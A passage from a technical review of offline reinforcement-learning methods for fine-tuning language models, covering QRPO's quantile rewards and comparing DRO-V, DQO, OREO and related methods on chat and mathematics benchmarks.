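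The published measurements suggest the opposite. DRO-V's results stayed fairly stable in the learning-rate tests described earlier. RPO was less stable in one setting, the 783-million-parameter model at τ = 0.1, where its win rate over the starting model was 59.5% with a standard deviation of 19.6 points. The claimed instability is therefore plausible for data far from the policy, but nobody has demonstrated it. The RPO paper acknowledges that RPO can't extrapolate beyond the recorded responses and suggests learning an approximation of V̂ in future work, which would bring back the value function.

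### Replacing the reward with its quantile

Matrenok and colleagues presented a different solution at NeurIPS 2025, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). It starts from the fact that the partition function depends only on the distribution of the reference policy's rewards. If that distribution were the same for every prompt, V* would be too.

QRPO therefore replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

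q(x,y) = probability that r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y), for y′ drawn from π_ref

A response that beats or equals 90% of the reference's responses gets a reward of 0.9. If rewards are continuous, so that ties have zero probability, the quantiles of the reference's own responses are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. For example, exactly 30% of them fall below 0.3. The partition function is then an elementary integral:

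Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/τ) dt = τ · (exp(1/τ) − 1)

The corresponding value, τ log Z, is the same for every prompt and any reference policy. It is 0.541 at τ = 1, 0.770 at τ = 0.1 and 0.954 at τ = 0.01. Training minimises the squared residual with q as the reward and this constant as the value, so it needs only one recorded response per prompt and no value network.

**Estimating the quantiles.** The quantile is unknown, so before training QRPO draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them and estimates the quantile as the fraction that score no higher than the recorded response. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true quantile, or 0.095 when q = 0.9 and n = 10. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and τ = 0.1, estimating Z directly would take around e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt.

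That comparison exaggerates the advantage, because quantile rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.29. Rescaling the original rewards to the same spread reduces the e¹⁰⁰ in the formula to about 4,000, which is still too many for most purposes. Much of the difference therefore comes from using a smaller spread of rewards at the same τ, which makes the optimisation weaker.

Unlike the direct estimator, the quantile estimate is also correct on average for any n. Even with one reference response, where the estimate can only be 0 or 1, the average over repeated draws is the true quantile. A policy trained with squared error fits the average target, as long as it doesn't memorise the noise in individual records. More training data can't remove the direct estimator's downward bias.

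The number of reference samples needed in practice depended on the training data. Matrenok and colleagues varied this number for a Llama model trained on Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model. One or three samples per prompt were enough there, since most training responses scored higher than nearly everything the reference model generated. When the training responses came from the reference model itself, performance improved steadily with more samples.

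By the optimality condition, the constant value should act as a threshold, with a response gaining probability only if its quantile is above it. At τ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.77, so only the top 23% of the reference's responses should gain probability. At τ = 0.01 it is roughly the top 5%. Matrenok and colleagues checked this on a dataset where the better response to each prompt had an average quantile of 0.91 and the worse one 0.45. At τ = 0.1, the better responses gained probability and the worse ones lost it. At τ = 0.01 and below, where the threshold is at least 0.95, both lost probability.

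This is good evidence that the constant can replace a value function, but it weakens one of their arguments for QRPO. They argue that pairwise losses often lower the probabilities of both responses and shift probability to unseen text, and that fixed targets for each response avoid this. But their best chat results came at τ = 0.0003, where QRPO also lowers the probability of almost every response in the data and relies on the network to shift probability to better ones. They report that such runs improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply, and they advise against such small values when training a model for many tasks.

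**Results.** Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and selected the best on validation data. The fourth method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Model and dataset | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
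| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO came first or tied for first each time, but its lead was clear only for Llama on UltraFeedback. It used one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback.

They also report that QRPO and REBEL showed less length bias than DPO and SimPO, measured by how strongly a response's length predicts its log-ratio. They attribute this to their reward model, whose developers trained it to resist length bias, and suggest that converting its scores to preferences brings the bias back. Even so, QRPO's Llama model trained on UltraFeedback seems to have given unusually long answers. Its win rate was 65.6% without the length adjustment and 49.8% with it, the largest gap in the comparison.

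On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO raised the average reward, which is the share of tests passed, from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%. Matrenok and colleagues conclude that preferences lose information that absolute rewards keep. Lost information can't be the whole explanation, because REBEL uses the actual reward differences and did worse than DPO.

QRPO finds the optimal policy for a different reward, because its quantile transformation discards the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose the reference's responses to one prompt score between 0.50 and 0.51, and its responses to another score between 0 and 1. After the transformation, both sets of rewards run from 0 to 1. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 1.30 from the reference on every prompt, including prompts where all the responses are about equally good. Under the original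 objective with the same τ, a prompt whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.01 would get a divergence of 0.005. If small differences in score are mostly noise, QRPO can move the policy far from the reference for no real benefit.

Quantiles also lose information at the top of the scale, because any response better than everything the reference policy can generate has a quantile of 1, however good it is. Matrenok and colleagues suggest periodically replacing the reference with the trained policy and re-estimating the quantiles, which requires new responses.

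They also allow a further transformation f of the quantile, with the partition function

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/τ) dt

This can restore a bell curve, for example, but a single f can't restore differences between prompts. Restoring those would require estimating each prompt's mean and spread, and V* would again vary from prompt to prompt.

**Thumbs-up data.** QRPO is least suitable for the data that motivated DRO. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of p under the reference, a success has a quantile of 1 and a failure has a quantile of 1 − p, because every failure ties with all the others. The quantiles are no longer uniform, and

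Z = (1 − p) · exp((1 − p)/τ) + p · exp(1/τ)

which depends on the prompt through p. Matrenok and colleagues derive a general version of this formula for rewards with few possible values and propose estimating the probabilities by counting. A developer who has a good estimate of p could calculate V* for the original reward just as easily.

The transformed reward is also weakest on prompts with low success rates, where improvement matters most. A success earns only p more than a failure, where p is the success rate. On a prompt with a 1% success rate at τ = 0.1, the optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^0.1, or about 1.1, compared with e¹⁰, or about 22,000, under the original reward. Like stage 1 of A*-PO, QRPO needs a reward model if the data contain only users' clicks.

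### What each method needs

The table assumes that training reaches the minimum of each loss. "Bias" means that the policy at that minimum differs from the optimal policy for the original reward.

| Method | Data for each prompt | Value network | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | One scored response | Yes | None with full coverage and an accurate value |
| DPO | Two responses and a preference | No | None with full coverage if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model |
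| IPO | Two responses and a preference | No | Ignores how much better the preferred response is |
| REBEL | Two scored responses | No | None with full coverage |
| DRO-P | One scored response | No | Pulls the values of different prompts together |
| KTO | One response labelled good or bad | No | Ignores prompt difficulty and the sizes of rewards |
| RPO | Several scored responses | No | Moves all probability onto recorded responses |
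| QRPO | One scored response, plus scored samples from the reference | No | Optimises quantiles instead of the original rewards |

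## How do jointly trained methods compare with simpler ones?

The three main jointly trained methods, DRO-V, DQO and OREO, appeared in May, October and December 2024 respectively. Each outperformed almost every simpler alternative it was tested against. But the margins on mathematics were often only a few points, the models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and each method's developers ran the tests themselves.

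### DRO-V and KTO on chat responses

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO, the other method designed for single responses. They trained two sizes of T5 on UltraFeedback, for 40,000 steps with the smaller model and 20,000 with the larger, and asked PaLM 2 which of two responses was more helpful:

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V beats the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
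| KTO beats the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V beats KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rows imply that DRO-V should beat KTO 64% of the time at the smaller size and 55% at the larger. The third row is close to this, so the judge was reasonably consistent. DRO-V's lead over this version of KTO is also much larger than the sampling error of about one point.

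The advantage was smaller on the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially because the larger model trained for half as many steps and used values of τ chosen on the smaller one. Still, these results give no reason to expect the same advantage on a model a hundred times larger.

The tuning was fairer than in many such comparisons. Richemond and colleagues tried KTO at τ = 0.1, 1 and 5 and kept the best, while DRO-V used a default of τ = 1. That default was also the best of the same three values for DRO-V, so both methods were effectively tuned over the same values. But KTO did best at τ = 5, the highest value tried, where its win rate over the starting model was 67.5%, up from 61.9% at τ = 1, so a higher τ might have improved it further.

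DRO-V also had more information, because it used the numerical scores while KTO received only a label for whether each score was above or below the batch average. With real thumbs-up data, both methods would receive the same binary label for each response. DRO-V could still gain from estimating how hard each prompt is, but this experiment doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of finer scores.

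A more serious omission is ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses in UltraFeedback. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of DRO-V's gain came from imitating better responses and how much from learning to avoid worse ones.

The use of a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. Richemond and colleagues attribute DRO-V's wins to a mixture of helpfulness and concision, but the DRO-V response is longer in three of their printed examples. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, and the win rates are not corrected for length. The examples also show that the models were weak. When asked about the parts of an Ethernet cable, the DRO-V model described the wires as insulators, and the KTO model wrote that copper insulates them.

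### DQO on mathematics

Ji and colleagues compared DQO with DRO, DPO, KTO and rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on its own correct solutions. Rejection sampling is an important baseline because it uses the same data without a value network, a reference policy or any learning from failures.

They started from three models of about 7 billion parameters. One was the Gemma model from the ablations described earlier. Another, Qwen2.5-QwQ, was a Qwen maths model that they had briefly fine-tuned on 4,096 long worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Each model again learned from 20 of its own responses per problem, but Qwen2.5-QwQ trained on 8,919 harder, olympiad-level problems instead of GSM8K and MATH.

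The scores below are percentages of problems solved with greedy decoding, except for AIME 2024, where they are averages over 30 sampled responses per problem:

| Method | Qwen2.5-QwQ, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-QwQ, MATH | Qwen2.5-QwQ, AIME | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.57 | 58.56 | 14.33 | 39.65 | 17.04 |
| Rejection sampling | 82.03 | 71.40 | 23.11 | 53.60 | 21.74 |
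| DPO | 82.03 | 68.16 | 17.44 | 63.46 | 23.18 |
| KTO | 78.62 | 61.26 | 15.55 | 50.49 | 18.56 |
| DRO | 79.91 | 66.92 | 17.00 | 62.92 | 24.56 |
| DQO | 83.01 | 74.22 | 25.33 | 64.51 | 24.90 |

DQO scores highest in every column, but several of its leads are too small to be more than weak evidence that it is better. Its 2.8-point lead over rejection sampling on MATH with Qwen2.5-QwQ is about three standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent. The one-point lead on GSM8K is well within the noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 2.2-point lead there amounts to two-thirds of a problem.

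On Gemma, DQO is clearly better than rejection sampling but hard to distinguish from DRO. DQO and DRO differ by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH.

The methods differed least on the third model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Rejection sampling, DPO, KTO, DRO and DQO all scored between 57.5 and 59.1 on MATH, with DQO scoring highest. With random sampling, DPO scored slightly higher than DQO on GSM8K. Some of these scores differ between the running text and the results table (the starting model's GSM8K score is 72.77 in one and 76.19 in the other), which is another reason to give small differences little weight.

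DQO also took the longest to train. On eight A100 GPUs, training Qwen2.5-QwQ took about 1 hour with rejection sampling, 8 hours with DPO or KTO, 10 with DRO and 12 with DQO. Rejection sampling improved the model's MATH score by 12.8 points, compared with 15.7 for DQO.

### Why did rejection sampling beat DRO on one model and lose on another?

On Qwen2.5-QwQ, rejection sampling beat DRO by 4.5 points on MATH with greedy decoding and by 10.7 with random sampling. On Gemma, DRO beat rejection sampling by 9.3 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH. Ji and colleagues did not investigate this reversal, so the explanations below are conjecture.

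The share of failures DRO had to learn from can't explain why the ranking changed. About 25% of the responses from Qwen2.5-QwQ were correct, which is between Gemma's 19% on MATH and 31% on GSM8K.

Solution length is a more plausible explanation. Qwen2.5-QwQ wrote much longer solutions than Gemma, and some reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. DRO has one residual per response, so in a long solution it would penalise thousands of tokens for a single mistake. DPO and KTO also score whole responses, and both did worse than rejection sampling on MATH with this model. DQO, which has a residual for every token, did better.

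Later measurements make this explanation more plausible. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where correct and incorrect solutions share many steps, so that lowering the probability of an incorrect solution also lowers the probability of steps that correct solutions need. It reports that the updates from good and bad responses opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on a chat dataset or film reviews, and that on MATH the bad responses had consistently larger gradients. Rejection sampling avoids this conflict by ignoring failures, while DQO's importance weights reduce it.

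Differences in how far each method moved the model could also have contributed. Rejection sampling's learning rate was 20 times higher on Qwen2.5-QwQ (2 × 10⁻⁵) than on Gemma (10⁻⁶), while DRO's differed only 5-fold between the two models. DRO's rate on Qwen2.5-QwQ, 5 × 10⁻⁷, was the highest that Ji and colleagues tried, so DRO may have needed a higher one. A low learning rate can't be the full explanation, since DQO used the same rate and τ as DRO and also stopped after one pass through the data.

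The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy may also help explain these results. The starting Qwen2.5-QwQ model scored 76.6 on GSM8K with greedy decoding but only 69.3 with random sampling. Rejection sampling reduced this gap from 7.2 points to 0.9 and DQO reduced it to 1.1, but DRO left it at 7.3. A model that has seen only a few thousand long solutions may often go wrong by picking an unlikely token, and a long solution gives it more chances to do so. Training on its own correct solutions would make it pick such tokens less often. Gemma started with almost no gap (39.7 greedy, 37.9 sampled), so it had less to gain from this.

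### OREO on mathematics and household tasks

Wang and colleagues tested OREO on two mathematical models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. As in the DQO experiments, the training data were the starting models' own attempts at GSM8K and MATH problems:

| Method | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
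| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO beats the best alternative by 2.0 to 2.4 points in every column. Each lead is about two standard errors or less, but chance is unlikely to explain such similar leads in all four columns.

Uneven tuning is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues list one fixed setting for each baseline and don't describe a hyperparameter search. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, KTO's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of OREO's, and KTO finished within a point of the starting model on both tests, so it may have barely trained. Rejection sampling used the same learning rate as OREO, which makes the comparison between those two more informative.

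On DeepSeekMath, the choice of data may have put rejection sampling at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues kept at most four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem, and generally no more correct than incorrect ones. If the model solved a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, rejection sampling had only one correct solution to learn from, while OREO could also learn from the incorrect one.

The other test was ALFWorld, the simulated household. A 2-billion-parameter model made five attempts at each training task, and the developers then measured how often the trained model completed new tasks within 40 steps:

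| Method | Familiar environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 79.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| OREO | 80.7% | 79.1% |

In familiar environments, OREO completed two more of the 140 tasks than rejection sampling did. In new environments, it completed 13 more of the 134 tasks than DPO and 14 more than rejection sampling, though these gaps are only about two standard errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that OREO generalises better because it learns from failed attempts. DPO also learned from failures and barely improved, so how a method uses them must matter too. OREO also made three passes through the training data in this test, while rejection sampling and DPO made one.

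Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the mathematics problems, using each newly trained model to generate data for the next round. OREO improved in all three rounds and stayed ahead of the other methods, while rejection sampling was levelling off by the third. They present these results only as a graph. They attribute the difference to each new model making new kinds of mistakes, which OREO can learn from and rejection sampling discards. This is plausible. However, from the second round onwards the training is no longer strictly offline, because it uses fresh responses from the current model.

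### Comparing the results across papers

Accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable because the starting models and data differ. Both mathematics papers include rejection sampling, however, so we can measure every other method against it. The table shows the difference on MATH in percentage points, with greedy decoding for the first three models:

| Starting model | DPO | KTO | DRO | DQO | OREO |
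|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-QwQ | −3.2 | −10.1 | −4.5 | +2.8 | – |
| Gemma | +1.4 | −3.2 | +2.8 | +3.2 | – |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | −1.1 | −2.0 | – | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 0.0 | −0.3 | – | – | +2.0 |

The jointly trained methods beat rejection sampling by 1.6 to 3.2 points when their own developers tested them. DQO's one negative result comes from Wang and colleagues' reproduction, which scored 49.4 on MATH, 0.9 points below rejection sampling. That difference is within the noise, but the reproduction, which may have been imperfect, showed none of the advantage on MATH that DQO's developers reported.

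Ji and colleagues' tuning also favoured the jointly trained methods. For DRO and DQO, they considered five values of τ, three learning rates for the policy and two for the value network, giving 30 possible combinations. They trained for up to five passes through the data and kept the best checkpoint. For DPO, they considered six combinations and trained for one pass, and they used DPO's settings for KTO. They don't mention a separate validation set when describing the tuning. If they chose the best runs using the test problems, this would inflate the scores of the methods with the most runs.

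Another limitation is that the accuracy scores count a correct final answer even if the reasoning was unsound. In the GSM8K tests by Ji and colleagues, the answer also had to follow a particular marker, so some of Gemma's improvement could have come from learning the format. More fundamentally, the theory concerns reward minus τ times the KL divergence, while the main comparisons in all three papers use only win rates or accuracy. A method could score higher by moving further from the reference policy, without being better at solving the regularised problem.

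### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Independent tests of these methods are hard to find. Two overviews, *LLM Post-Training* (2025) and Patel's, describe OREO without rerunning it. Most existing tests come from papers presenting a rival method, such as the RPO paper described earlier, in which DRO seemed to learn very little.

The closest thing to a test of DRO on a newer model comes from Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*. Two of them, Richemond and Tarassov, had also worked on DRO, so the group had more reason than most to implement it properly. Their method, ShiQ, learns a value for every partial response without a separate value network. It relies on the fact that adding the same constant to all the logits for the next token leaves the probabilities unchanged. The level of the logits is therefore free to encode the value:

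V(s_t) = τ · (v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t))

Here v(s_t) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at that point in the text, and v_ref(s_t) is the same quantity for the reference model. ShiQ puts this value into OREO's residual, which runs from each token to the end of the response. Subtracting v_ref makes the value zero at the start of training. Otherwise, the loss would change the model even if every reward were zero.

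Clavier and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on public datasets of helpful and harmless conversations, and scored its responses to 128 held-out prompts with a reward model. ShiQ matched a method that learns from pairs of scored responses, while DRO and DPO reached a more limited range of rewards. The researchers also plotted reward against KL divergence, which is closer to what the theory predicts than accuracy alone. Although the results appear only as graphs and the sample of prompts is small, they suggest that a separate value network is not essential. However, DRO's ablation had found that using the policy's logits as the value worked badly.

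More recent work on offline training for reasoning often leaves the jointly trained methods out. Oh and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on eight responses to each MATH problem. The main baselines were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two variants of it, KTO, a simple offline policy gradient, and an offline version of A*-PO. DRO, DQO and OREO are all missing. A*-PO is the nearest relative, since the original method fits the same squared residual with an estimate of V* calculated in advance. These are average accuracies over seven mathematics benchmarks:

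| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.75 | 43.56 | 29.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.79 | 45.73 | 28.96 |
| DPO | 47.85 | 45.58 | 29.66 |
| KTO | 46.23 | 46.36 | 29.32 |
| A*-PO, offline | 44.82 | 46.01 | 29.64 |
| Offline policy gradient | 46.26 | 47.38 | 29.67 |
| Future Policy Approximation | 51.77 | 49.39 | 30.86 |

The offline policy gradient in this table has neither a value function nor a KL penalty. It raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones, weighting each update by the solution's current probability, adjusted for length. It did slightly better than A*-PO on all three models, though the difference on Llama is negligible.

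Future Policy Approximation, Oh and colleagues' own method, changes only the weight, computing it from a predicted future probability instead of the current one. The prediction extrapolates the change in the logits since the start of training. As a result, training pushes down a failed solution's probability less strongly even before that probability has fallen. The improvement held across three training runs with different random seeds.

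KTO beat supervised fine-tuning on all three models here, and by more than five points on Qwen3-4B-Base. Its poor results in the DQO and OREO papers therefore seem to come more from the settings than from a weakness in the method.

The value of importance weights is also disputed. DQO's ablations showed that it depended heavily on them, but *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), which argues for training reasoning models offline, cites evidence that they are often ineffective or unnecessary for language models. It also says that the best examples in the dataset generally limit what offline training can achieve, and recommends offline training mainly for models that already perform well.
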